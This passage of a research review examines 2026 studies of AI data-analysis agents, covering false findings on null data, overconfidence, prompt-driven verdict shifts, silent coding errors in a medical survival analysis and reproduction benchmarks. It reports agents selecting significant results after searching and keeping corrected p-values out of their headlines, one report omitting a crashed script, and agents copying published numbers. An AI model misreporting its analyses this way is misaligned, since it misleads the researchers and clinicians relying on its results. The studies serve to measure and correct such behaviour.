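All four agents found predictability in null data more often than the regression test did. The submitted model usually forecast less accurately than the historical mean, even when the agent had said it would do better. The agents' stated probabilities were too high by 18 percentage points for Opus, 21 for Sol, 31 for Terra and 46 for Qwen3-32B.

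The win rates depend on the mix of samples. Almost a third of the samples had no signal, and a model with the right predictor can still lose over a 360-month period because of bad luck or a poorly estimated coefficient. The agents also couldn't know how many samples contained a signal, which excuses part of their overconfidence. The mean is easy to beat for a series as seasonal as the clinic's, so the experiment is more relevant there to finer claims, such as the claim that adding weather data will improve on the seasonal-naive forecast.

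Opus and Terra detected more of the real signals than the regression test, but they also raised more false alarms. To check whether they were better at detecting signals or only reported them more often, Liu loosened the regression test until it raised as many false alarms as each agent, then compared detection rates at an R-squared of 1%. The commercial agents' rates were 3 to 10 percentage points below the test's when it was calibrated on freshly simulated samples, and between 1 point below and 11 points above when it was calibrated on the agents' own samples. All these differences are within the margin of error. Qwen3-32B's rate was clearly lower than the test's under both calibrations, by 42 and 26 points respectively.

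Two features of the design may make the agents look worse than they are. The only signal was linear, the kind the test is designed to detect, so the agents' ability to build more complex models gave them no advantage. The null samples were also unusually misleading. At least one predictor looked significant before correction in 51% of the 80 null samples used for this comparison, compared with 39% in a much larger simulation.

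Liu also calculated how accurate the forecasts would be for someone who used the agent's model after a positive verdict and the historical mean otherwise. With a true R-squared of 1%, the average out-of-sample R-squared, measured against the historical mean, was 0.16% to 0.17% for the commercial agents, −5.74% for Qwen3-32B and 0.23% for the regression test. All four agents did worse than the historical mean on the null samples of the main design.

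### How one sentence changed the verdicts

The instructions set no standard of evidence, so the false alarms in the table don't show that the agents missed a 5% target. In another experiment, Liu added a sentence telling the agents to give a positive verdict only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, taking into account every specification they had evaluated.

| | Null samples, no rule | Null samples, 5% rule | R-squared of 1%, no rule | R-squared of 1%, 5% rule |
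|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

For this comparison, Liu reran Sol and Terra without the rule, because OpenAI might have changed the models behind those names since the earlier runs. The figures for these two models therefore differ a little from those in the earlier table.

The rule nearly eliminated the false alarms. On the null samples, 100 verdicts changed from positive to non-positive and none changed the other way. But Sol and Terra also lost most of their real detections. A regression test strict enough to raise false alarms in only 1% of null samples would still find about 25% of the signals, while Sol found 6% and Terra found 15%. Opus did better, finding 45% compared with about 39% for an equally strict test, though this comparison is rough.

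A sentence about earlier research also had a large effect. One version stated that prior studies pointed to a real signal, and another that success was very unlikely. On the same 160 samples, switching from the pessimistic version to the optimistic one raised the share of positive verdicts from 32% to 61% for Opus, from 19% to 59% for Sol, and from 34% to 87% for Terra. Some shift is reasonable, since a human analyst would also take credible earlier research into account, but these swings are large for a single sentence with no details.

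Liu discloses a flaw in the wording experiment. The simulated returns came from a limited pool of past shocks, so some sequences repeated, and some of the agents' models forecast returns by matching the repeats. Under the assumptions least favourable to the result, the gap for Terra shrinks from 53 to 42 percentage points.

A user can also let a fixed test decide whether there is a signal. When Liu applied one to the submitted forecasts over the 360 later months, its false alarm rate was at most 5%, but with the commercial agents' forecasts it detected only 25% to 28% of the strongest signals. Some of the loss in detection is unavoidable, because 360 months of data carry less information than 700.

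### A request for one compelling finding

Gunsilius and colleagues, also in November 2026, gave their agents a looser task. They simulated 100 evaluations of an employment programme, each with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. In the prompt, they told the agents that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study, and invited them to compare outcomes, dates and groups of participants and decide which finding to lead with.

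| Agent | Lead finding with p ≤ 0.05 | Of these, opening gave no concrete reason for doubt | Of these, report corrected for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 | 85% | 58% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88 of 100 | 70% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 | 31% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 | 35% | 96% |

The researchers had asked the agents for something compelling, so searching was part of the task, and the rates of 54% to 98% are not error rates for an agent with a fixed question. Even an analyst who tested only the nine outcomes at both dates would find at least one p-value below 0.05 about 60% of the time if the tests were independent, and the agents could also split the participants by age, sex or site.

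The chosen tests were individually valid. Gunsilius and colleagues took programs that Luna had written for similar datasets and ran them on new null data, and the programs gave significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. The false findings in the table therefore came from choosing among valid tests after seeing the results.

The prompt also told the agents to discuss the fact that the finding was exploratory, and most did more than that. Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all their significant findings for multiple tests somewhere in the report, and the median number of tests they stated was between 312 and 378. A reader of the whole report would often have found a good reason to doubt the main result. But the agents never submitted the corrected p-value as their result, and only 7% to 25% of these reports gave it in the opening.

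An agent might behave unusually on simulated data, so Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the test with data from three published studies. They shuffled the treatment in two of the datasets and invented a treatment in the third, so every true effect was again zero. Luna's headline result was statistically significant in 97% of these 102 runs.

### The replay correction

An agent can start again with no memory of its earlier attempt, which a human analyst can't do. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure how much the agent's choice of analysis depended on the result, and to correct the p-value for that dependence.

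1. The agent analyses the full dataset, reports a p-value and saves a program that repeats only the chosen test.
2. The researcher draws random subsamples, for example 200 of the 2,000 participants, and runs the saved program on each. A subsample counts as favourable if its p-value is at or below the reported one, and as unfavourable otherwise.
3. The agent starts afresh, with the original prompt, on a number of subsamples of each kind. The researcher records how often it chooses the same analysis again, meaning the same outcome, population, statistical model and null hypothesis.
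4. The researcher adjusts the reported p-value with the formula

corrected p = p × a₁ / [p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀],

where a₁ is the share of favourable subsamples on which the agent made the same choice and a₀ is the share of unfavourable ones. If the two are equal, the choice didn't depend on the result and the p-value stays the same. The larger a₁ is compared with a₀, the more the p-value rises.

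Gunsilius and colleagues tried this on a well-known survey of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, taken before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992. They asked for the most statistically compelling finding among the analyses that the agent could justify. Luna reported that the increase had added 2.97 employees per restaurant, with p = 0.025. In the replays it chose the same analysis on 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the unfavourable ones. The formula gives

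0.025 × 0.126 / (0.025 × 0.126 + 0.975 × 0.072) = 0.043.

The corrected p-value is still below 0.05, but it was estimated from a limited number of replays, and its upper 95% confidence bound is 0.052. The stricter version of the test requires that bound to be below 0.05, so the finding is not significant under that version.

Reviewing the analyses one by one would have missed this problem. GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed Luna's replayed analyses and judged 98.5% of them methodologically sound. Gunsilius and colleagues compared the options Luna had, such as measuring employment by full-time employees or by total headcount, and found that Luna chose each option at least twice as often when that option gave the most significant result.

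On the same data, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the most significant result in 97% of its replays, and it chose its original analysis about 90% of the time on both favourable and unfavourable subsamples. Its p-value of 0.041 needed no correction. But the same model had led with a false finding in 74 of the 100 simulated evaluations, so a model's good record on one task is weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

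On the simulated null data, the correction reduced Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%, but the corrected test misses more real effects than a test fixed in advance would. When Gunsilius and colleagues included a real effect on employment in the data, the corrected test detected it 49.5% of the time, compared with 79% for a test fixed in advance. For a larger effect, the rates were 88% and 99%.

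A simpler approach is to have the agent count its tests and apply the usual correction for multiple testing. On the restaurant data, Sol counted 26 specifications, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas the replay correction gave 0.053. Sol's count also varied from 6 to 194 across subsamples. The count omits analyses that Sol would have tried if the data had looked different, so correcting for it doesn't guarantee protection against false findings. It can also be large enough that the correction hides real effects. In 49 simulated datasets that had a real effect and for which Sol had chosen the same analysis, 30 findings remained significant after correcting for Sol's count, and 39 did after a correction for how Sol had selected them.

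### Assumptions and cost

The replay correction holds only under several assumptions, and some of them are demanding:

- The user fixes the prompt in advance. If someone reads the first answer and asks the agent to look again, the replays can't reproduce that person's choices.
- The agent's code is correct, and its description of the analysis is accurate enough for the researcher to recognise the same choice in another run.
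- The chosen test would be valid, at least in large samples, if someone had fixed it beforehand.
- The agent favours significant results at least as strongly on the subsamples as on the full dataset. More replays can't compensate if this is false.
- The agent chooses the same analysis reasonably often. In 19 of the 99 simulated evaluations, Luna never chose its original analysis again, so Gunsilius and colleagues had no estimate for those and counted them as not significant.
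- The sampling units are independent of each other.

The last assumption excludes ordinary time series. The clinic's 72 monthly figures depend on each other, and an agent could not analyse seasonal patterns in the usual way from a random selection of them. The method could work for data from many independent clinics, because the researcher could sample whole clinics and keep each one's months together. With thirty clinics, though, the subsamples would be very small.

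The replays also require a lot of computation. The 5.1% figure required 640 for each dataset, and the restaurant example took 3,000. Running the saved program on a subsample is fast, but in some experiments the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose the analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues use a small pilot to decide how to divide the replays between favourable and unfavourable subsamples. This reduced the number they needed by a factor of three to five, but one p-value still takes hundreds of agent runs.

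### Shuffled columns and harmless changes

A check that takes less work is to ask an agent the same question about the real data and about a shuffled copy. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (April 2026), using GPT-5.2-Codex and eleven public datasets. Each dataset came with a question, such as whether smaller classes go with better school results, and the agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

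To make the null version, the researchers at Berkeley and Microsoft shuffled every column separately, which breaks all the relationships between columns. They then made small changes to both versions that shouldn't change a competent analyst's answer. They added irrelevant columns, replaced the column names with neutral labels, swapped the names around, or put a sentence before the question that expressed a strong belief that the answer was yes or that it was no. They ran each of the five changes 20 times on each version, which gave 100 answers about the real data and 100 about the shuffled data for every dataset.

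Swapping column names may not be harmless, but the type of change explained less than 6% of the variation in scores for every dataset. The leading sentences therefore mattered much less than in Liu's experiment. This may be because the prompt told the agent to base its answer on statistical significance.

The Yes check tests whether the average score on the real data is reliably above 50. The Overlap check measures how much the scores on real and shuffled data overlap, from 0 (completely separate) to 1 (identical). A dataset passes this check if the overlap is below 0.2. The table shows five of the eleven datasets.

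| Question | Average score, shuffled | Average score, real | Overlap | Yes check | Overlap check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking instructors get better ratings? | 7 | 70 | 0.00 | pass | pass |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 30 | 53 | 0.10 | pass | pass |
| Do smaller classes go with better results? | 17 | 56 | 0.28 | pass | fail |
| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 21 | 28 | 0.55 | fail | fail |
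| Does children's reliance on the majority vary with culture and age? | 32 | 34 | 0.84 | fail | fail |

Five datasets passed both checks, five failed both, and one passed only the Yes check. Rewolinski and colleagues correctly say that a yes is not well supported in six of the eleven, but in five of those six the agent's average answer was already no, with scores between 21 and 34. High overlap with the shuffled data is expected if the relationship doesn't exist, so these five results don't indicate that the agent was wrong. They matter mainly to a user who runs the agent only once, because the agent answered yes in at least one run on every one of the eleven datasets.

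Only the class-size dataset had an average answer of yes and failed a check. The agent still scored the real data 39 points higher than the shuffled data on average, so it clearly responded to something in them. The dataset failed because the scores on the real data were erratic, with a standard deviation of 20, and some were as low as those on noise. The threshold of 0.2 is also a choice, and the dataset would have passed at 0.3.

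Rewolinski and colleagues also tested the checks on simulated outcomes. When the outcome was pure noise, every dataset failed both checks. In a more demanding comparison, the columns explained 1% of the variation in the outcome instead of none. The question about mortgages and one about red cards in football no longer passed, because in large datasets an effect of that size is enough to produce a yes answer. A user who cares whether an effect is big enough to act on can set that percentage accordingly.

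The number of runs needed varied widely across datasets. For eight of the eleven, 5 to 10 runs gave the same classification as all 100 at least 95% of the time. For the class-size data, sets of fewer than about 50 runs agreed with the full set less than half the time, and the mortgage data needed about 100 runs.

### Clear questions, wrong answers and stated confidence

On the shuffled data, the agent's average scores were between 7 and 32, which means it usually gave the correct answer, "no". The experiment by Gunsilius and colleagues used newer models but found much worse results, with false-finding rates of 54% to 98%. The gap is probably mostly due to the tasks, since the shuffled-data experiment asked a fixed question and told the agent how to judge the evidence, while Gunsilius and colleagues asked for a finding.

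The mistakes that remained were often visible in the agent's own explanation. In one run on shuffled data about whether having children reduces extramarital affairs, the agent gave a score of 80 although its regression had a p-value of 0.87, apparently because it read a high p-value as strong evidence. In another, on whether age, sex and help from others affect how efficiently chimpanzees crack nuts, it gave a weak yes because one of the three factors had a p-value of 0.012.

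Rewolinski and colleagues also tested whether an agent could replace the repeated runs by estimating how stable a conclusion was. A second agent read each analysis and its code, without running anything, and estimated how many of 100 slightly different reruns would give a higher score. The rank correlation between these estimates and the actual share of higher scores was 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data, so the estimates were least informative on null data, where users most need a warning. Most estimates were between 30 and 70. The task was made harder by several datasets whose scores differed by only a few points from run to run, which left little to predict.

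In Liu's experiment, the agents that did the analysis also stated the probabilities, and these were no more useful. In all 3,990 runs of the commercial agents without the 5% rule, the agent gave a positive verdict exactly when its stated probability of beating the historical mean was at least 50%. Once the verdict was known, the exact probability, such as 55% or 80%, added almost nothing to a prediction of which models would beat the mean.

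## Agent analyses compared with a known reference result

Null data can expose false positives, but they can't show whether an agent correctly analyses real data that contain effects. To test that, researchers can give an agent a dataset that experts have already analysed and compare its code and numbers with theirs. This comparison is especially good at finding silent errors, which produce no error message.

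### An eye hospital's records

In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 between February and July 2026 on records from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. An earlier study had followed 7,802 eyes with neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina that doctors treat with repeated injections. That study's researchers had released their data and R script. One of them, Dun Jack Fu, also worked on the test.

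The test had 27 runs, with three repetitions of each combination of three modes and three levels of instruction. In Chat mode the model only converses, in Code mode it also runs code on the user's computer, and in Cowork mode it can choose its programming language and strategy. At the first level, the agent was given only the data, and it proposed research questions. At the second, it was given the aim of analysing three outcomes, and it wrote and carried out its own analysis plan. At the third, it was given a detailed plan that the researchers had based on the published methods. Only the 18 runs at the second and third levels produced numbers to compare with the reference.

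### Survival curves and hazard ratios

One outcome was the time until an eye could read at least 70 letters on a standard chart. Some eyes never get there while the hospital is following them, so a simple average of the recorded times would be misleading. A Kaplan-Meier survival curve solves this by tracking the share of eyes that have not yet reached the goal, using only the eyes still under observation at each moment. Suppose that 10 of 100 eyes reach the goal in the first month, which lowers the curve to 0.90. If 20 eyes then drop out of the records and 7 of the remaining 70 reach the goal in the second month, the curve falls to

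0.90 × (1 − 7/70) = 0.81.

The median is the time at which the curve reaches 0.5.

The hazard is the rate at which eyes reach the goal at a given moment, among those that haven't reached it yet. A Cox model describes how this rate depends on variables such as age or starting vision:

hazard(t) = baseline hazard(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …).

The hazard ratio for a variable is exp(b). In the reference analysis, the hazard ratio for starting vision was 1.434 per five letters, so at any given time, an eye that started five letters better reached the goal at a rate about 43% higher than an otherwise similar eye.

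The table shows the results for this outcome. Five runs reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 per letter, which is the same result in an unusual unit, since it equals about 1.44 per five letters (1.075⁵).

| Instruction and mode | Eyes in the analysis, three runs | Hazard ratio per five letters, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5,978 | 1.434 |
| Aim only, Chat | 5,794; 5,794; 5,794 | crashed; 1.44; 1.44 |
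| Aim only, Code | 5,794; 5,794; 5,794 | 1.44; 1.44; 1.44 |
| Aim only, Cowork | 5,978; 5,978; 5,794 | 1.427; 1.329; 1.427 |
| Detailed plan, Chat | 5,978; 5,978; 5,978 | 1.260; 1.219; 1.430 |
| Detailed plan, Code | 5,978; 5,978; 5,978 | 1.264; 1.436; 1.430 |
| Detailed plan, Cowork | 5,978; 5,809; failed | 1.433; 1.261; failed |

### The 184 missing eyes

All six Chat and Code runs that received only the aim, and one of the Cowork runs, analysed 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978. Wu and colleagues traced the loss to a one-character difference in the code that selects the eyes. The code used a strict inequality, which leaves out cases exactly on the boundary, as "more than 12 visits" leaves out a patient with exactly 12.

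The mistake was not apparent from the output, because 5,794 is a plausible number of eyes and the result texts correctly gave it as the number the script had used. Losing 3% of the eyes did little harm in this dataset. The hazard ratio for starting vision barely changed, and five of the runs matched the reference on concordance, a measure of how well the model ranks the eyes. The loss could have mattered more if the eyes on the boundary had differed systematically from the rest.

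The detailed plan nearly eliminated this error. Seven of the eight completed runs that received it had the right number of eyes, although the study's text says all eight did.

### A variable that should have been left out

The detailed plan excluded the number of injections from the Cox model and explained why. An eye that takes three years to reach the goal has time for more injections than one that gets there in three months, so the count is partly a result of the outcome that the model is meant to explain. All eight completed runs with the detailed plan still included the number of injections. A Cowork run that wrote its own plan also included it, although that plan, one of the two best in the study, had excluded it.

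In four of the eight runs, the hazard ratio for vision at the start was within 1% of the reference. In the other four it fell to between 1.219 and 1.264, so the estimated advantage of starting with vision five letters better shrank from 43% to between 22% and 26%. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower values in the Chat and Code runs to the extra variable, injection count, but its presence alone can't explain them, because the four accurate runs included it too. A footnote to their table also describes injection count as a required variable that the agents failed to treat as changing over time, which doesn't fit the explanation in the text. The difference probably came from how each run used the variable.

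More guidance didn't bring the agents closer to the reference on every measure. Seven of the nine runs with only the aim were within 1% of the reference hazard ratio, compared with four of the eight completed runs with the detailed plan. These samples are too small to show that the plan made the results worse. But a reader who checked only the plan would have missed the error in each of these runs.

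### Too many rows

An analyst can let a variable change during follow-up by cutting each eye's history into intervals, with one row per interval. The reference analysis had 35,949 rows. One Cowork run with the detailed plan used Python instead of R and produced 83,088 rows.

The agent's model had a concordance of 0.867, compared with 0.749 in the reference. Concordance is the share of comparable pairs of eyes in which the model gives the higher risk to the eye that reaches the goal first, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Wu and colleagues attribute the increase to the excess intervals. In a correct analysis, splitting an interval without changing its variables doesn't affect a Cox model's estimates, because each eye still contributes only one row at any moment. The script probably built the rows wrongly or compared them as if they were separate eyes.

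This error made the model look better, so it would have been easy to welcome. The clearest warning was the number of rows in the log, but only someone who knew roughly how many to expect would have noticed it. In the same run, the agent also reversed the direction of an effect on another outcome. It reported that eyes with better starting vision "paradoxically" kept good vision for a shorter time, and it interpreted this confidently. An eye doctor would probably have questioned that claim but not the figure of 0.867.

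### What the agent did well

All nine plans the agent wrote itself used the right kinds of analysis and included the main variables. The median times were almost the same in all 17 completed runs, at 2.03 to 2.04 years for reaching 70 letters and 8.65 to 8.66 years for falling to 35 or fewer. Kaplan-Meier medians are fairly easy to get right because they need no model formula. The first error also barely affects them, since runs with 5,794 eyes and runs with 5,978 gave practically the same median.

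The written reports mostly matched the logs. The main exception was the run whose script had crashed, where the report described a corrected rerun without mentioning the crash. In the other runs, a wrong number in the log was usually repeated in the report, so comparing the two would not have exposed the error.

The agent could also check a model's assumptions, but rarely did so unless asked. In the original runs, no script tested the Cox model's main assumption, and only one run mentioned it. When Wu and colleagues later asked for diagnostic checks, the agent ran them in 17 of 18 runs. They give this figure once for a check on overlapping variables and once for the test of the main assumption.

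A clinician graded the longer narrative summaries on interpretation, clinical implications and agreement with the published study. Eight of 17 were satisfactory on all three, seven had minor issues, and two contained errors that could mislead a doctor. One of these two came from the run with too many rows. The other came from a run that got the hazard ratio for starting vision almost exactly right, but it claimed that one drug helped eyes reach 70 letters sooner, an effect the reference analysis had not found.

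Seven of the eight summaries graded fully satisfactory came from runs that had either lost 184 eyes from the data or included the extra variable. Most of these errors had little effect on the conclusions, so the grades weren't necessarily wrong, but a good summary is weak evidence that the code is correct.

### Why agreement between runs proved little

All six runs in Chat and Code mode gave the same wrong count of 5,794 eyes. They used the same model and instructions, so a tendency such as choosing a strict inequality affected them all. If each run had instead had an independent 10% chance of making the mistake, all six would make it only once in a million tries. Someone who saw only these six results might have taken their agreement as confirmation, but more runs would only have shown more clearly what this model usually does.

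The wrong hazard ratios also agreed with each other. Three runs with the detailed plan, one in each mode, gave 1.260, 1.264 and 1.261. A user who ran each mode once could have seen these three values and concluded the answer was about 1.26. Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement, because two different values for the same precisely defined quantity can't both be right. On open questions, though, runs can differ for legitimate reasons.

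### Why the reference is not simply the truth

A Cox model with a single hazard ratio for each variable assumes that the ratio stays the same throughout follow-up. Wu and colleagues tested the reference analysis and found that several important variables, including starting vision, violated this assumption. If the true ratio were 1.8 in the first months and 1.1 after several years, for example, 1.434 would be an average that describes neither period well. The reference script also treated all eyes as independent, although two eyes can belong to the same patient, which usually makes the results look more precise than they are.

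The distance from 1.434 therefore measures how closely an agent followed the earlier researchers, not how close it came to the true effect. An agent that had noticed the violation and fitted a better model would have produced an estimate further from the reference. Some of the lower grades for the summaries have the same weakness, since one reason for them was an effect that the published study hadn't reported. The three errors in the code are clearer evidence of mistakes, because they conflict with the intended analysis whatever the true effect is.

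The agent may also have had access to the published results. When Wu and colleagues asked the model about the study without giving it any files, it could retrieve the figure of 5,978 eyes and the hazard ratio of 1.43, possibly through a web search. But its runs reported 5,794 eyes, which is good evidence that they computed their results rather than copying them. The data had also been cleaned beforehand, so the test provides little evidence of how well an agent handles messy records.

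### With the original code, and without it

Agents do much better when they only have to run an existing analysis. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 published papers. The agent receives the original data and code and has to report a result, such as one coefficient to three decimal places. The researchers ran all the code by hand three times and kept only results that exactly matched the published ones every time. The scores therefore measure how well an agent can run working code, not how well it can design an analysis.

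| Agent | Tasks correct | Papers with every task correct | Tasks without a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 93.4% | 78.0% | 0% |
| Codex (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 62.1% | 35.8% | 17.8% |

Claude Code always delivered an answer, so none of its mistakes appeared as visible failures. Codex sometimes failed visibly, but about a quarter of the answers it did deliver were wrong. If each number in a ten-number report had a 93.4% chance of being right, independently of the others, the report would be free of errors only about half the time.

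Ten of the tasks lacked the necessary data, so the correct answer was "No Data". Both agents got all of these right at first. When Alizadeh and colleagues added the published paper to the folder, accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% for Claude Code and 90% for Codex, because the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper. A comparison with a reference is therefore a fair test only if the agent can't see the reference.

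Without the original code, an agent has to make many small decisions. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, gave agents the data and a description of the methods for 48 papers whose results other researchers had already reproduced. Depending on the agent, 78% to 91% of the coefficients it produced had the same sign as the published ones. Always guessing a positive sign would have matched 68%. An error analysis by language models traced the largest share of the differences to descriptions that were incomplete or didn't match the original code. For example, one paper didn't explain which number in the data stood for the Democratic Party, so one agent guessed 100 and another guessed 200. Both scripts would have run, although only 200 was correct.

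*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of Claude Code and Codex on 72 published coefficients from a single study. With the original code, newer versions of both agents reproduced the numbers exactly. Given only a description of the methods, they almost never matched all the digits, but they agreed with the published sign and significance in 69% (Claude Code) and 78% (Codex) of cases. The reference contained an error here too, since the published table gave one coefficient two significance stars when its legend allowed only one.

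### Plans for data from a fitness tracker

Some questions have no reference result because several analyses would be reasonable. For these, experts can grade the analysis plan instead. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that answers questions such as "am I getting more fit?" from a user's wearable data. Its data science agent writes an analysis plan and then the code. The paper compares the agent's plans with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model it was built on, using a scoring guide that data scientists helped write. A language model graded the plans, and its scores agreed well with those of human experts.

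| Score | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Data science agent |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether there are enough data | 5.3% | 66.5% |
| Whole plan | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| Code tests passed at the first attempt | 58.4% | 75.5% |

The agent and the base model didn't differ significantly in their choice of statistical tests, because the base model was already good at it. The base model's main weakness was that it hardly ever checked whether the user had worn the device on enough days to support an answer. As in the eye study, skipping a basic check was a more common error than choosing the wrong method. Heydari and colleagues designed their agent to look for missing data and then graded it with a guide that gives points for doing so, so the large gain mainly shows that the instructions worked. Even so, the agent lost a third of the available points on this item.

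For the code tests, experts wrote 173 small cases with known answers, including some with very little data. When a script crashed, the agent could read the error message and try again up to five times, which raised its pass rate only from 75.5% to 79.0%. Most of the remaining failures probably produced no error message, as in the comparison of agents and chatbots by Galiani and colleagues. Gemini 2.0 Flash is now an old model, so the percentages are of limited use.

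### What carries over to forecasting

Forecasters can eventually compare their forecasts with the actual values, a reference the eye study lacked. An agent doesn't need to reproduce anyone's model, since two models with different coefficients can forecast equally well. The error rates don't carry over to forecasting, because they come from particular models and tasks, and the eye study involved follow-up intervals and selection rules that a monthly series doesn't have.

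The kinds of error do carry over, and testing on held-out data won't always reveal them. Suppose an agent computes the seasonal-naive forecast for the first clinic with a strict inequality that drops December of year 5. The forecast for the next December is then 575 visits, from year 4, instead of 610. It misses by 61 visits instead of 26, which raises the seasonal-naive forecast's mean absolute error for the year from 24 to 26.9. The agent's own model looks better by comparison, although its forecasts haven't changed.

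Using a variable that the user has excluded can do more damage. If the variable leaks information, as the number of prescriptions written in the month to be forecast does, the error on the held-out months falls and the mistake looks like an improvement. A faulty merge causes a problem similar to the extra intervals. If the agent joins 72 months of visits to a weather table with two stations, it gets 144 rows, and any test that treats them as independent understates the uncertainty. As with the 83,088 rows, counting them is enough to find the problem.

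Claims about causes, such as whether the text-message reminders raised attendance, resemble the eye study more than forecasts do. Next year's visits will show whether the forecast was accurate, but not how many patients would have come without the reminders.

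## Repeated runs on one dataset: differing choices and the pull of the prompt

Most questions put to agents have no reference result. Researchers can still study how much answers to them vary by using a many-analysts design, in which analysts work independently on the same question and data. Because the data never change, differences between the answers must come from the analysts' choices or mistakes. In the best-known example, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

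Human projects of this kind take months or years to organise. Agents can do the same work in hours, and a researcher can change one sentence of the prompt and nothing else, then see whether the answers change.

### Five thousand runs on three datasets

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) collected 4,946 runs on three questions. One was the question about referees. Another asked whether AI assistance slows programmers down, using data from a randomised trial. The third used American election surveys to ask whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely. For each question, the researchers specified the quantity to estimate, such as the difference in the probability of a red card, so the agents couldn't disagree just because they had measured different things. The agents still chose how to clean the data, which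 variables to control for, which model to fit and how to compute its standard errors.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open Qwen3 language models did the analyses. Each worked under five versions of the prompt, which Bertran and colleagues call personas. A separate AI auditor then read every session and excluded runs with serious faults, such as invented results or estimates of the wrong quantity.

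| What the prompt told the agent | Runs that the auditor excluded |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the expected answer | 23% |
| The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| The hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Search for the strongest defensible evidence in favour | 53% |
| The same, with that goal above all else, and keep quiet about it in the report | 57% |

Agents with the same data and question often reached opposite conclusions. For television news, the estimates ranged from negative to positive even among the runs that passed the audit. Changing the model affected how often agents found support for the referee and programmer hypotheses, but made less difference for television news.

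The prompt had a larger effect. Compared with the sceptical prompt, the most aggressive one raised the share of runs that supported the hypothesis by 34 percentage points on television news and by 66 on the programming trial. Most of that rise came from the two prompts that required a search. Telling the agent that the hypothesis was true, instead of probably false, made only a modest difference. Few honest users would write the aggressive prompts, which told the agent to use one-sided tests and avoid held-out data and corrections for multiple testing.

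Excluding the faulty runs narrowed the gap between prompts but didn't close it. The auditor had an advantage over ordinary readers because it saw the code and every intermediate result. It was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models tested. Under the neutral prompt, it excluded only 5% of Sonnet's runs, compared with 19% to 29% for the other models. Sonnet may have been the best analyst of the four, or it may have missed mistakes that it would have made itself.

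Human economists also disagree widely. Serafin Grundl compared them with agents on the same causal questions. The two groups had similar median estimates, with more extreme estimates among the humans, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026).

### The estimates stayed and the verdict moved

An agent can be biased in its choice of analysis or in the conclusion it draws from the results. Alizadeh and colleagues measured these biases separately, in the same study as the test on 72 published coefficients described earlier. They asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already examined with the same survey data. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each analysed the data twenty times under each prompt.

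Neither agent settled on one standard analysis. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run and Codex 18, compared with 16 per team in a sample of twenty human teams. Most 95% confidence intervals included zero for both agents and for the humans. Similar shares found support for the hypothesis: 8 of 72 human teams, 2 of 20 Claude Code runs and 3 of 20 Codex runs.

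Alizadeh and colleagues then tried two other prompts. They opened one by telling the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and that it favoured tougher immigration laws. In the other, a confirmatory prompt, they asked the agent to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
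| Estimates significantly in favour, neutral prompt | 18.7% | 23.4% |
| Estimates significantly in favour, confirmatory prompt | 26.0% | 24.7% |
| Runs that supported the hypothesis, neutral prompt | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Runs that supported it, prompt with a stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Runs that supported it, confirmatory prompt | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The confirmatory prompt therefore reversed Claude Code's usual verdict, although its estimates changed little. The reversal came from the rule for turning many estimates into one answer. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code stated such a rule in advance in 11 of its 20 plans, for example that at least four of six estimates had to be negative and significant. It quoted the rule in 10 of its 20 conclusions. Under the confirmatory prompt, it stated a rule in eight plans and quoted one in only two conclusions. Agents rarely relaxed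 a rule openly, though one run called the hypothesis supported because 16 of its 18 main estimates were in the predicted direction. More often they wrote no rule, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without one concluded that the hypothesis was supported.

The experiment doesn't firmly establish that the estimates didn't change. An increase from 18.7% to 26.0% is not negligible, and with twenty runs per prompt, a moderate shift could easily have been missed. The average also covers every estimate in a run, so it doesn't show whether the agent gave the most favourable ones more prominence. Even so, a small shift in the estimates can't account for 16 additional verdicts in favour. Stating the decision rule in the prompt would address this weakness, much as Liu's sentence about the 5% level did for claims of predictability.

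### Wording that makes the search sound legitimate

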